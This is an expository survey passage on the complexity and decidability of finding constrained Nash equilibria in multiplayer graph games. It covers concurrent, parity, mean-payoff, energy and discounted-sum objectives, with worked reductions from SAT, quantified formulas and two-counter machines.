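With reachability objectives, Eve has to keep the token away from the targets of all suspected losers, which is a single safety objective. Safety objectives are harder for her because, for each loser, the token must visit one of that player's bad states or the player must drop out of the set of suspects. An algorithm can record which losers it has dealt with, but this takes a copy of the graph for every subset of losers. Bouyer and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by solving the game only after a deviation, when there are few suspects and the number of subsets is at most the size of the transition table.

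Büchi games remain easy. The algorithm still starts with large components and removes unsafe states, but it must also remove individual transitions, because a state may be safe when the players leave it by one joint move and unsafe when they leave by another.

For objectives given by automata, an earlier algorithm by Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig took doubly exponential time. The exact complexity is less clear, because the abstract of *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Büchi Objectives* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2011) describes the problem for deterministic Büchi automata as complete for exponential time, while the longer 2015 article gives only PSPACE as the lower bound. The table therefore uses the weaker result.

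A user may care how many players win but not which ones. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) studies this kind of requirement, which a single pair of threshold vectors cannot express. The upper bounds are the same as for the constrained problem with reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Muller objectives. Where the algorithm guesses a lasso, it counts the winners instead of comparing them with the thresholds.

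### Why parity games become harder

In a turn-based parity game, the deviator is known, so stopping them means solving a two-player parity game. In a concurrent game, several players may be suspected of deviating, and a single response may have to make them all lose. The parity objectives for the suspects combine into a Streett objective. Deciding whether Eve can achieve it is in coNP and can be coNP-hard, so even a polynomial algorithm for two-player parity games would not remove the difficulty.

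The hardness proof uses a small game that tests whether a Boolean formula is unsatisfiable. Player 1 repeatedly picks a clause with three literals. Players 2 and 3 then each choose a number from 0 to 2, and the sum modulo 3 determines which literal the token visits. A player who knows the other's number can steer the token to any of the three literals.

We number the variables from 1 and give the literals of variable j these priorities:

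| Vertex | Priority for player 2 | Priority for player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The variable j | 2j − 1 | 2j |
| Its negation | 2j | 2j − 1 |

Let j be the lowest-numbered variable with a literal that the token visits infinitely often. If the token visits both literals of j infinitely often, the least priority is odd for both players, so both lose. If it visits only one infinitely often, exactly one player wins.

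When the formula is unsatisfiable, player 1 can make both players lose. Player 1 keeps track of an assignment in which the most recently visited literal of each variable is true, and always picks a clause that this assignment makes false. Every literal in that clause is false, so whichever one the token visits next becomes true. Any variable visited infinitely often therefore alternates between true and false forever.

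When the formula is satisfiable, player 1 cannot stop both player 2 and player 3 from winning. Either of them could deviate so that, in each clause, the token always visits the first literal that a fixed satisfying assignment makes true. Both deviations produce the same play, so player 1 cannot tell which player deviated. The token never visits both literals of a variable, so one of the two players wins and therefore has a profitable deviation.

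To use this as a test, Bouyer and colleagues add a state before the small game, at which players 2 and 3 each choose an action. The token bypasses the small game if the actions match and enters it, with both players as suspects, if they differ. An equilibrium in which players 2 and 3 both lose can keep passing through this state only if the formula is unsatisfiable. By contrast, an equilibrium can keep passing through the co-Büchi construction with one player per variable only if that construction's formula is satisfiable.

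The full reduction combines both tests to decide whether the number of satisfiable formulas on a list is even, a problem that is complete for P with parallel NP queries. For each formula in turn, player 1 claims that it is satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the token goes through the matching test. The graph has two copies of each stage to record whether the number of satisfiable formulas remaining must be even or odd. Player 1 wins by returning to the start infinitely often. This is possible in the required equilibrium only if every recurring claim is correct and the total is even.

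The upper bound uses the same counting method as the algorithm for turn-based Rabin games. Only polynomially many sets of suspects can follow a deviation, so the algorithm can query all of them in one batch. Bouyer and colleagues note that if strategies could depend on actions, the constrained problem for parity games would again be in NP.

### Equilibria may not exist

Simultaneous moves remove the guarantee that a pure Nash equilibrium exists, as matching pennies shows. Two players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wins if the numbers are equal, and player 2 wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser could have won by choosing the other number.

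Neither player can force a win in matching pennies, so the construction that proves equilibria exist in turn-based games does not work here. The game still has an equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin. Alluwaym and colleagues note that concurrent games with safety objectives always have a Nash equilibrium, though it may have to be mixed, as in matching pennies. Some two-player concurrent games with Büchi objectives have only approximate equilibria.

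Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is therefore nontrivial in concurrent games. Bouyer and colleagues show that it is hard by adding a round of matching pennies before another game.

Suppose we want to know whether player 1 can force a win in a two-player game G. We add a new starting state where both players choose a number. If the numbers differ, the token enters G; if they are equal, it goes to a sink. Player 2 now wins only at the sink, and player 1 wins only by winning G.

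- If player 1 can force a win in G, the new game has no equilibrium. From the sink, player 1 would switch to entering G and win there. From G, player 2 would switch to the sink.
- If player 1 cannot force a win in G, the players can plan to go to the sink, with player 2 ready to make player 1 lose in G. Player 1 then has no profitable deviation, so this is an equilibrium.

This argument requires that one side can always force its result in G, which is true if G is turn-based. In that case, deciding whether any equilibrium exists, without constraints, is at least as hard as deciding whether player 1 is unable to force a win.

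A similar addition replaces a lower threshold. Suppose we want an equilibrium of G in which player i wins. We add a new player e, who wins if the token enters G, and let i and e play matching pennies at the start. One outcome sends the token into G, and the other sends it to a sink where i wins and e loses.

No equilibrium of the new game ends in the sink, because player e would switch to entering G. There is also no equilibrium in which play enters G and player i loses, because player i would switch to the sink. The equilibria of the new game therefore correspond to the equilibria of G in which player i wins. If several players must win, we add one such round for each of them and can reuse player e.

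This method does not work for upper thresholds, which require a player to lose. With parity objectives, we can get round this by adding a player with the opposite objective and requiring that player to win. In a safety game, the added player would need a reachability objective, so Bouyer and colleagues use another construction. They add rounds of matching pennies at the end of the game, which any player who has not yet lost would use to avoid losing. An equilibrium then exists only if all the players required to lose have already visited a bad state.

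As a result, plain existence has the same complexity as constrained existence for every kind of objective in the table of concurrent games, apart from the gaps that remain for Streett objectives and automata.

### Short descriptions of large tables

All these results assume that the input lists the full transition table. If each of 30 players has two actions at a state, the table has more than a billion entries for that state. A rule such as "go to t if an odd number of players choose 1, and otherwise go to u" can be much shorter. Some inputs therefore describe the transitions with a list of Boolean formulas, and the first formula that is true determines the next state.

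Bouyer and colleagues show that with such descriptions the constrained problem is PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives. The short input no longer limits the number of suspects. Under the rule above, each of the 30 players can change the next state alone, so all of them are suspects after one unexpected step.

The proof uses the set of suspects to store an assignment of truth values. It starts from a formula in which an opponent ("for all") and a helper ("there exists") take turns choosing the variables' values. Each variable x has two players, A and B. Under the rules, B cannot be the deviator if the token visits the state for "x is true", and A cannot be if it visits the state for "x is false". Once all p variables have values, the remaining suspects encode the assignment, so 2^p different sets are possible.

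In the planned play, the token goes to a sink where player 0 wins and all the others lose. A deviator can instead take the token through the variables, choosing the values of the "for all" variables while player 0 chooses the rest. The deviator can then challenge any clause, and player 0 must name a literal in it. If player 0 names x, the token goes to a state where B can move to a winning state. This doesn't break the equilibrium if x is true, because B is not the deviator, but if x is false, B could have made the whole deviation in order to win. If player 0 names a negated variable, A takes B's place. Player 0 therefore needs a true literal in every clause, whatever the deviator chooses, so an equilibrium in which player 0 wins exists exactly when the original formula is true.

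Bouyer and colleagues prefer full transition tables partly because short descriptions hide the differences between objectives. They also note that no encoding of transitions is short for every game, because there are too many possible tables.

### Pure strategies, no chance and visible states

The suspect game requires pure strategies and deterministic transitions. If the planned strategies are randomized, an unexpected state may result from chance rather than a deviation, so it is unclear which players are suspects.

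Bouyer, Markey and Stan prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* that the constrained problem is undecidable for mixed strategies, even with three players who have reachability objectives. Chance moves also make it undecidable. In *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) give an exponential-time algorithm for an approximate version of the problem in games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do.

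The assumption that players see only states also covers games where they see actions, because we can record the latest joint move in the state. Games where players see less than the state require a new construction, which Bouyer (2017) provides in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*. In Bouyer's model, all players receive the same signal after each joint move, and each player also remembers their own actions. For example, a device in a wireless network might learn the total load but not what each of the other devices is doing.

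Bouyer's epistemic game extends the suspect game to this setting. For each player, Eve's position records the states where the token could be if that player had deviated. Adam chooses the next signal instead of the next state. Eve may propose different joint moves for different possibilities, but a player who cannot tell two possibilities apart must take the same action in both.

In one of Bouyer's examples with three players, a signal shows that either player 1 or player 3 has deviated. Player 2 cannot tell which, so has to choose one action for both cases. Whichever suspect is innocent knows that the other deviated and can help player 2 punish them. Player 2 also has a deviation that the others do not notice, so they carry on as planned. The equilibrium still holds because player 2 gains nothing from this deviation.

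Bouyer uses this construction to solve the constrained problem when the public signal determines the players' payoffs and their objectives are omega-regular. The construction does not extend to arbitrary private signals, for which even the existence problem without constraints is undecidable with three players. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (2019) adapts the epistemic game to players who send each other messages. Eve's position must then also record which players could have deviated without every player knowing yet.

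## What if players care about more than winning or losing?

A player may have several goals, or may want to reach a target quickly or earn a high average reward. For such a player, a deviation is profitable if it leads to a play they prefer to the planned one. The constrained existence problem remains decidable for many kinds of preference. Its complexity depends largely on how easily we can describe the plays a player would prefer.

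### Several objectives and an order

Bouyer and colleagues give each player a list of n objectives, either all Büchi or all reachability, and an order that ranks the possible results. A result is a string of n bits. With three objectives, 011 means the play satisfies the second and third but not the first. Such preferences could model the trade-off between bandwidth and energy use in a wireless device.

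The table shows six orders for n = 3. Results separated by commas are equally good.

| Order | A result is better if it | Ranking from worst to best | 100 against 011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | satisfies at least one objective instead of none | 000; all others | Equal |
| Conjunction | satisfies all objectives instead of only some | all others; 111 | Equal |
| Counting | satisfies more objectives | 000; 100, 010, 001; 110, 101, 011; 111 | 011 is better |
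| Subset | satisfies everything the other result does, and more | No single ranking; one chain is 000; 100; 110; 111 | Incomparable |
| Maximise | satisfies an objective with a higher number | 000; 100; 010, 110; 001, 101, 011, 111 | 011 is better |
| Lexicographic | satisfies the first objective on which the two differ | 000; 001; 010; 011; 100; 101; 110; 111 | 100 is better |

A Boolean circuit can describe any other order: it takes two results and outputs whether the second is at least as good as the first. Some orders need a circuit of exponential size, but small circuits suffice for the six in the table. These six are also monotonic, meaning that satisfying more objectives never makes a result worse.

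The thresholds are now results instead of single bits. For each player, the outcome must be at least as good as their lower threshold and no better than their upper one.

Under the subset order, two results may be incomparable, so it matters how an equilibrium is defined. Bouyer and colleagues require every deviation to lead to a result that is at most as good as the planned one, so a deviation to an incomparable result also breaks an equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses between two vertices, a and b, where the token then stays, and has the Büchi targets {a} and {b}. Choosing a gives the result 10, and choosing b gives 01. Neither result is at most as good as the other, so this game has no equilibrium, even though it is turn-based. If only strict improvements broke an equilibrium, both choices would be equilibria. Bouyer and colleagues say that their techniques could be adapted to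 that definition.

Their complexity results are as follows.

| Order | Büchi: value problem | Büchi: constrained existence | Reachability: value problem | Reachability: constrained existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction, maximise | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Subset | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Conjunction, lexicographic | P-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
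| Counting | coNP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Monotonic circuit | coNP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The algorithms handle simultaneous moves, but the entries are the same for turn-based games because each hardness result already holds for them. In concurrent games, deciding whether any equilibrium exists has the same complexity as the constrained problem, except possibly for conjunction and lexicographic orders on Büchi objectives, where Bouyer and colleagues show only that deciding existence is P-hard and in NP.

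### Why "maximise" is easy and "counting" is hard

Suppose a player has Büchi targets T1, T2 and T3 and uses the maximise order. If the planned play satisfies only the first objective, the player prefers exactly the plays that visit T2 or T3 infinitely often, which is an ordinary Büchi objective with target T2 ∪ T3. The thresholds use the same set. The recurring part of the play must avoid T2 ∪ T3 if the player may get at most level 1, and must visit it if the player must get at least level 2.

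The polynomial algorithm for Büchi games therefore needs few changes. For each component, it works out every player's level instead of just who loses, and deletes the vertices from which some player could force a higher level. When a component shrinks, the levels can only fall, so an unsafe vertex stays unsafe. Bouyer and colleagues report implementing this algorithm in a tool called Praline.

The subset order works the same way. A player with result 100 gains from any play that visits T2 or T3 infinitely often, because such a play satisfies an objective that the planned play does not.

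With counting, an upper threshold can leave a choice of which objectives to satisfy. For example, "at most one of these two objectives" allows the play to satisfy either one. Many such choices together can encode a Boolean formula. We reuse the graph of the earlier reachability reduction, where player 0 chooses a literal of A, then of B, then of C, but let the token return to the start after each round. For each clause of the 3SAT formula, player 0 has a Büchi objective whose target set contains the clause's literals, and player 0 must satisfy all three objectives. These objectives alone would be trivial to satisfy, since the token could visit A in some rounds and ¬A in others.

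We prevent this by adding a player for each variable. Player A has two objectives, to visit A infinitely often and to visit ¬A infinitely often, and the thresholds let player A satisfy at most one of them. Players B and C have similar objectives and thresholds. From some point on, the token must therefore stick to one value for each variable, and these values must make every clause true. No player can gain by deviating, because player 0 already has the best possible result and the others never move. So the required equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

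Under the maximise order, the same thresholds would not encode a choice between A and ¬A. If ¬A is player A's higher objective, an upper threshold of level 1 rules out visiting ¬A infinitely often, while level 2 allows visiting both literals infinitely often.

Counting objectives also makes it harder to work out what a player can force. In another game by Bouyer and colleagues, an opponent controls every move. In each round, the opponent picks a value for each of n variables and then a literal from each clause of a formula. Player 1 has one objective for each of the 2n literals, which is met if the opponent picks that literal infinitely often, in either part of the round. Player 1 always meets at least n objectives, and the opponent can hold the number to exactly n only by keeping to a satisfying assignment. Player 1 can therefore guarantee n + 1 objectives exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

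The constrained problem is still in NP because the punishing strategies need no memory. Bouyer and colleagues show that the coalition can replace any strategy with a memoryless one. For every play the new strategy allows, the old one allowed a play that visits at least the same vertices infinitely often. Under a monotonic order, the deviator therefore can't do better against the new strategy than against the old one.

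As in Streett games, a memoryless punishing strategy is easy to check. Here it is enough to look at whole strongly connected components, because if the deviator gains nothing by cycling through a whole component, it also gains nothing by cycling through part of it.

Conjunction and lexicographic orders lie in between. A player can pursue several Büchi objectives by visiting the targets in rotation, so the value problem stays easy. But a threshold such as "anything short of all objectives" does not specify which objective fails, so the reduction with one player per variable works again.

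### Why reachability is harder

A player who pursues Büchi targets in rotation only has to remember which target comes next. With reachability objectives, the player may have to remember which targets the token has already visited, and n targets allow 2^n possibilities.

For example, suppose player 2 first moves the token to x or ¬x, and player 1 then moves it to y or ¬y, where the game effectively ends. Player 1 wants to reach both of the target sets {x, y} and {¬x, ¬y}. After x, player 1 must choose ¬y, and after ¬x, player 1 must choose y. This always works, which corresponds to the fact that the following formula is true (∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists"):

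∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)

If player 1 had to choose first, player 2 could always spoil one of the targets, so the formula that begins with ∃y ∀x is false.

Longer games of this kind can represent any formula whose variables are set by two players taking turns. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, so the value problem is PSPACE-hard for a player who wants to reach every target. The earlier reduction from the value problem shows that it is also PSPACE-hard to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which player 1 misses at least one target.

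This last step needs an upper threshold that allows every payoff except the one where all objectives are met. With three objectives, 110 is such a threshold under the conjunction, counting and lexicographic orders, but the subset order has none, since 110, 101 and 011 are incomparable. The constrained problem for the subset order is only NP-complete, because a player who has reached some targets gains by reaching any other one, so the coalition only has to keep the token away from a single set of vertices.

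Polynomial memory is enough for all the orders on reachability objectives. An algorithm can track the current position together with the set of visited vertices. This set never shrinks, so a play repeats a pair of position and set after a polynomial number of steps, and the algorithm can explore one play at a time.

### Comparing two plays with an automaton

A player who wants to reach a target as soon as possible has infinitely many levels of satisfaction, which no finite list of objectives can express. In *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, Bruyère and Raskin (2025) describe preferences with a deterministic parity automaton that reads one vertex from each of two plays at every step and accepts if the player prefers the second play to the first.

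The automaton for reaching a target set T sooner has three states and starts in "waiting".

| Current state | Vertex of the first play | Vertex of the second play | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Not in T | Not in T | Waiting |
| Waiting | Not in T | In T | Yes |
| Waiting | In T | Any vertex | No |
| Yes | Any vertex | Any vertex | Yes |
| No | Any vertex | Any vertex | No |

"Yes" has priority 0, and the other two states have priority 1. For example, if T = {t} and the automaton reads s s s t t … as the first play and s s t t t … as the second, it stays in "waiting" for two steps and moves to "yes" at the third, so the player prefers the second play. If both plays reach T at the same step, or neither ever reaches it, the automaton rejects because neither play is better.

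These automata can also express all the orders on objectives described above, discounted sums with an integer discount factor, and mixtures such as "reach T sooner and, if tied, visit U infinitely often". Each player has a separate automaton, so the game graph need not record what the players care about. This can make the description exponentially shorter.

A player's preferences don't have to form a ranking. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a player who compares options by cost, performance and reliability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. This player may prefer p to q, q to r and r to p.

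A strategy profile is an equilibrium if no player can deviate to a play they prefer to the outcome. With these preferences, even a one-player game may have no equilibrium. Suppose a player can keep the token on v0 or move it to v1, where it stays. The player wants to reach v1 as late as possible, but would rather reach it eventually than never. Waiting k + 1 steps is then always better than waiting k, and leaving at any time is better than waiting forever.

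Bruyère and Raskin prove that an equilibrium always exists if each player's preference is a preorder that automata can check by reading the two plays separately. The result covers a player who sorts plays into finitely many grades, but not one who cares exactly when a play reaches a target.

### From doubly exponential time to polynomial space

Bruyère and Raskin solved the constrained problem with a game between two provers and a challenger. The short lassos of Bouyer and colleagues do not help here, because shortening a play can change who arrives first.

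The first prover builds the outcome edge by edge. The challenger may at some point deviate for one player, and the second prover then answers for the coalition. Together, the provers must show that the deviator does not prefer the new play. The first prover must not see whether the challenger has deviated, or it could change the rest of the planned outcome to make the deviation look worse.

This hidden information makes the game slow to solve. In addition, each position records the state of every player's automaton, so the number of positions is already exponential in the number of players. The resulting algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the number of players.

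Bruyère and colleagues used alternating automata to lower the bound to polynomial space. A nondeterministic automaton accepts an infinite word if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. An alternating automaton can also split into several copies that must all accept. It can therefore represent a game, with choices as one side's moves and splits as the other's.

Their construction starts with a two-player game and generalises the idea of a value. For a player who wants a large number, the value is the best number that the player can guarantee. For arbitrary preferences, Bruyère and colleagues define it as a set of plays:

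Val(v) = {π : the player has a strategy from v whose every outcome they prefer to π}

If a player wants to reach T quickly and can guarantee reaching it within four steps but no fewer, this set contains the plays that take more than four steps or never reach it. The definition also works when there is no best guarantee, such as when the player wants to reach v1 as late as possible.

An alternating automaton recognises this set by reading π while simulating a second play ρ. When the player owns the current vertex of ρ, the automaton chooses the next vertex. When the opponent owns it, the automaton splits into one copy for each outgoing edge. Each copy stores the current vertices of π and ρ and the state of the preference automaton, and accepts if the player prefers ρ to π. For a graph with n vertices and a preference automaton with m states, 1 + n²m states are enough.

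To find equilibria, Bruyère and colleagues build a similar automaton B_i for each player i, in which the coalition makes the choices. B_i accepts π if the coalition can follow π for as long as player i does, and can respond to any deviation by player i so that player i does not prefer the result to π. The automaton needs one extra bit to record whether ρ has left π.

A play π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when every automaton B_i accepts it. In that case, the coalitions' strategies serve as punishing strategies, and they never conflict because only one player can be the first to leave π.

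This removes both causes of the high complexity. All copies of an alternating automaton read the same word, so the planned outcome cannot depend on a deviation, and hidden information is no longer needed. The automaton for the intersection starts by splitting into one copy for each player, so the sizes of the automata are added instead of multiplied. With 20 vertices and 20 players who each use the three-state automaton above, the players' automata have 3^20 combinations of states, about 3.5 billion. The alternating automaton needs only about 20 · (20² · 2 · 3) = 48,000 states.

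In this setting, each player's threshold is a lasso, and the player must prefer the outcome to it. A small automaton can check this for each player, and the algorithm adds these automata to the intersection. To decide whether the combined alternating automaton accepts any play, the algorithm can translate it into a nondeterministic one of exponential size, which it generates piece by piece during the search and never stores as a whole.

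The problem is therefore in PSPACE, and Bruyère and Raskin had already shown that it is PSPACE-hard, even with one player. It remains PSPACE-complete if the condition on the outcome is a formula of linear temporal logic, which can also express upper thresholds.

Checking whether a given lasso is an equilibrium outcome is much easier. Bruyère and Raskin reduce it to two-player parity games, so it now takes polynomial time. The hard part is finding the lasso, which may be exponentially long.

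### Long-run averages

Bansal and colleagues proved that automata reading two plays in step cannot compare the plays' long-run averages, so games with such averages need a different method. For some other numerical objectives, the constrained problem is undecidable. Brice proves this for energy objectives, where a running total must never fall below zero.

In a multiplayer mean-payoff game, every edge carries a reward for each player. If player i earns r_0, r_1, r_2, … along a play, the payoff is

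lim inf (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(n−1)) / n as n grows.

The lower limit (lim inf) is needed because the average may swing up and down forever without converging. The payoff is then the lowest level the average keeps returning to.

Player i's value at a vertex v, written val_i(v), is the highest payoff that i can guarantee from v against all the other players. A play is the outcome of a pure equilibrium if and only if every player's payoff is at least their value at every vertex the play visits. The proof is the same as for winning regions, except that the coalition now holds a deviator to their value at the vertex where the deviator left the play. When players only win or lose, the value is 1 in a player's winning region and 0 elsewhere, so this condition reduces to the earlier test.

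The following game has two cycles, a loop on u and a loop on v. Player 1 owns u, player 2 owns v, and the token starts on u.

| Edge | Reward for player 1 | Reward for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u to u | 0 | 3 |
| v to v | 3 | 0 |
| u to v, v to u | 0 | 0 |
| u to e, v to e | 0 | 0 |
| e to e | 1 | 1 |

Either player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by moving to e, and neither can guarantee more, because the other can also move there. Every value is therefore 1, and a play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when both players get at least 1.

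| Play | Payoffs | Equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on u | (0, 3) | No: player 1 would move to e |
| Each round has one loop on u and one on v | (3/4, 3/4) | No: both would move to e |
| Each round has two loops on each | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Each round has ten loops on each | (15/11, 15/11) | Yes |
| Round j has j loops on each | (3/2, 3/2) | Yes |

In the second row, a round takes four steps and earns each player 3. Longer rounds earn more per step because the token spends a smaller share of its time moving between u and v, which earns nothing. In the last row, this share tends to zero. No lasso gives both players 3/2, since a cycle that uses both loops must also use the edges between u and v. For the thresholds x = y = (3/2, 3/2), the answer is therefore yes, but only strategies with infinite memory achieve these payoffs.

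An algorithm can calculate how often the play should use each edge, since looking for a short lasso is not enough. In the example, let p and q be the shares of time spent on the loops at u and v, so the players' average payoffs are 3q and 3p. The thresholds above require p = q = 1/2. The players cannot both get 8/5, because p + q would have to exceed 1.

In general, such conditions form a system of linear inequalities. If the averages keep oscillating, the system needs one set of shares for each player's low point. For example, if the token alternates between u and v and each stay is as long as the whole play before it, both averages oscillate between 1 and 2, so the payoffs are (1, 1). *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) shows how to decide in polynomial time whether a graph has a path whose averages lie within given bounds.

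This leads to an NP algorithm for the constrained problem in turn-based games:

1. Compute every player's value at every vertex.
2. For each player i, guess z_i, the highest of player i's values that the play will meet.
3. Delete every vertex where some player i has a value above z_i.
4. In the remaining graph, look for a path that gives each player i at least x_i and z_i and at most y_i.

When Ummels and Wojtczak wrote their paper, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for the first step. An NP algorithm could avoid needing one by also guessing memoryless optimal strategies, which prove that the values are correct. The 2026 algorithm for mean-payoff games computes the values directly. If the number of players is fixed, the second step has only polynomially many guesses to try, so the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

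Ummels and Wojtczak prove that, with any number of players, the constrained problem for pure strategies is NP-complete. The co-Büchi construction with one player per variable also shows NP-hardness if we replace its objectives with rewards. Player 0 earns 1 at every step outside the sink and must get a payoff of 1. Player B earns 0 at each visit to the literal B and 1 at every other step, including in the sink. If the formula has three clauses and the token visits B once per round, player B gets 5/6 and would move to the sink from any vertex for ¬B. The token can therefore visit ¬B only if it visits B so rarely that player B's average is 1.

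Restricting the players to memoryless strategies makes the problem NP-hard even with three players. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this by a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a graph has a cycle that visits every vertex exactly once. Player 0 owns all n vertices and earns 1 at every step. Player 1 earns 1 whenever the token leaves the starting vertex, and player 2 earns 1 whenever it leaves any other vertex. The thresholds require payoffs of at least 1/n for player 1 and (n − 1)/n for player 2.

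A memoryless strategy makes the token repeat a simple cycle. If the cycle has length m and contains the starting vertex, the payoffs are 1/m and (m − 1)/m, so both players get enough only if m = n. With memory, player 0 could combine shorter and longer cycles to reach the same averages, and it would be easy to calculate how often to use each.

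## Where does the problem become undecidable?

The constrained existence problem becomes undecidable when the players' incentives can force them to simulate a computer. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer to every instance in finitely many steps. The proofs below turn each two-counter machine into a game that has the required equilibrium exactly when the machine halts or, in some proofs, exactly when it runs forever.

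A two-counter machine has a finite program and two counters, each holding a non-negative integer. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is 0 and branch on the result. These machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide whether a given machine halts.

A finite graph can track the current instruction but not counters that grow without limit, so the proofs store the counters in the history of the play or in the players' probabilities. The player who carries out the instructions could cheat, for example by treating a counter as 0 when it is 3. The other players can then profit by deviating, so the simulation is correct in any equilibrium.

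### Objectives that count visits

Bouyer and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable for objectives that compare how often a play visits different states. They describe these objectives with Presburger formulas, which allow addition and comparison of whole numbers but not multiplication. The proof needs only one kind of comparison, which checks whether a play visits two sets of states the same finite number of times.

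The game has three players, A1, A2 and B. The value of counter 1 is the number of visits to a set of states S1 minus the number of visits to a set of states T1. Counter 2 works the same way with S2 and T2. Player A1 wins if the play visits S1 and T1 equally often, and A2 wins if it visits S2 and T2 equally often. Player B wins if the token reaches the halting state.

We can arrange the program so that both counters are positive whenever the machine halts. A1 and A2 then lose whenever a correct simulation reaches the halting state. The thresholds require A1 and A2 to lose and B to win.

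When the machine tests a counter, B claims that it is 0 or that it is positive, and the token moves to a state where the counter's A-player can leave the simulation permanently. If B claimed that the counter is positive, a player who leaves goes straight to a sink. If B claimed that it is 0, a player who leaves must first visit an extra state in S or T as many times as they like, but at least once, before stopping.

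| B's claim | Actual value | If the A-player leaves | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The numbers of visits stay different | No |
| Positive | 0 | The numbers of visits stay equal | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | The extra visits make the numbers different | No |
| 0 | Positive | Extra visits to T can make the numbers equal | Yes |

For example, after five increments and three decrements, the counter is 2. If B claims that it is 0, the A-player leaves, visits T twice more and stops with five visits to each set.

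If the machine halts, B can reach the halting state by making only true claims, while A1 and A2 never leave. B then wins, and neither A1 nor A2 can gain by deviating, so this is the required equilibrium. Conversely, in any such equilibrium all of B's claims must be true, because A1 or A2 could win by leaving after a false one. The play therefore follows the machine's actual computation, and since B wins, the computation halts.

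Bouyer and colleagues also adapt the game to two players with opposite objectives and show that even the value problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can compute what one player can force for these objectives. In the other games in this section, an algorithm can compute what each player can guarantee alone, so the difficulty comes from combining the players' incentives.

### Energy games

In an energy game, every edge carries an integer reward for each player, and a player wins if their running total never falls below zero. The total could represent the charge of a battery. Brice proves that the constrained problem for energy games is undecidable but recursively enumerable, which means an algorithm can eventually confirm every yes-answer but may run forever when the answer is no.

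A small construction simulates the machine using energy objectives. Each counter has a player P, who must win, and a player Q, who must lose. Both gain 1 when the counter increases and lose 1 when it decreases, so during the simulation their totals equal its value. Another player, player 0, chooses how the simulation continues and always wins because all its rewards are zero.

- If player 0 treats a counter as positive, the token takes an edge that subtracts 1 and then, if the value should stay the same, one that adds it back. If the counter was 0, P's total falls below zero, which violates the thresholds.
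- If player 0 treats a counter as 0, the token passes through a vertex where Q can pay 1 to leave for a sink with no further rewards. Q wins by leaving if the counter is positive and loses if it is 0.
- When the machine halts, the token enters a loop that costs both Q-players 1 per step and everyone else nothing.

An equilibrium within the thresholds therefore simulates the machine correctly. Until the machine halts, each Q-player has the same total as the corresponding P-player, so the Q-players can lose only in the final loop. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the machine halts.

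To see why an algorithm can confirm yes-answers, consider an equilibrium outcome in any energy game. Each loser's total falls below zero after finitely many steps. From then on, only the winners' totals matter, and these are non-negative whole numbers. By Dickson's lemma, the play must return to some vertex with every winner's total at least as high as before. Repeating the part of the play between these two visits forever keeps the winners' totals non-negative.

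Some lasso with the same winners is therefore also an equilibrium outcome. An algorithm can list all lassos and check them one by one. For each loser, it keeps comparing the player's current total with the least total from which that player could force a win, until the current total falls below zero. No computable bound limits the length of the lasso, so the algorithm can never stop searching and answer that none exists. If the players instead care about the long-run averages of the same rewards, the problem with pure strategies is NP-complete.

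### Discounted sums

In a discounted-sum game, later rewards count for less. With a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, a player who earns r_0, r_1, r_2, … receives

r_0 + λ·r_1 + λ²·r_2 + …

Brice proves that the constrained problem for discounted-sum games is co-recursively enumerable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every no-answer. Brice also proves that it is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which asks whether some infinite sequence made up of two given numbers, a and b, has a discounted sum of exactly t. Brice's thesis describes the decidability of the target discounted-sum problem as a long-standing open question.

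The target problem translates into a game in which player 0 decides at each step whether player 1 receives a or b. Player 0 always receives 0 and player 1 never has a choice, so every play is an equilibrium outcome. If the thresholds require player 1 to receive exactly t, an equilibrium that meets them exists if and only if the required sequence exists.

Suppose λ = 2/5 and the two numbers are 0 and 1. If the sequence starts with 0, its sum is at most 2/3, and if it starts with 1, its sum is between 1 and 5/3. The target therefore determines the first number, and no sequence has a sum strictly between 2/3 and 1. We subtract the first number from the target and divide by 2/5 to get the target for the rest of the sequence.

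For t = 1/2, the next targets are 5/4, 5/8 and 25/16. The twelfth is 6445/8192 (about 0.79), which no sequence can reach, so the answer is no. For another t, the targets might stay within the possible range forever without repeating. With λ = 1/3, by contrast, multiplying by 3 never introduces a new denominator, so the targets eventually repeat or leave the range.

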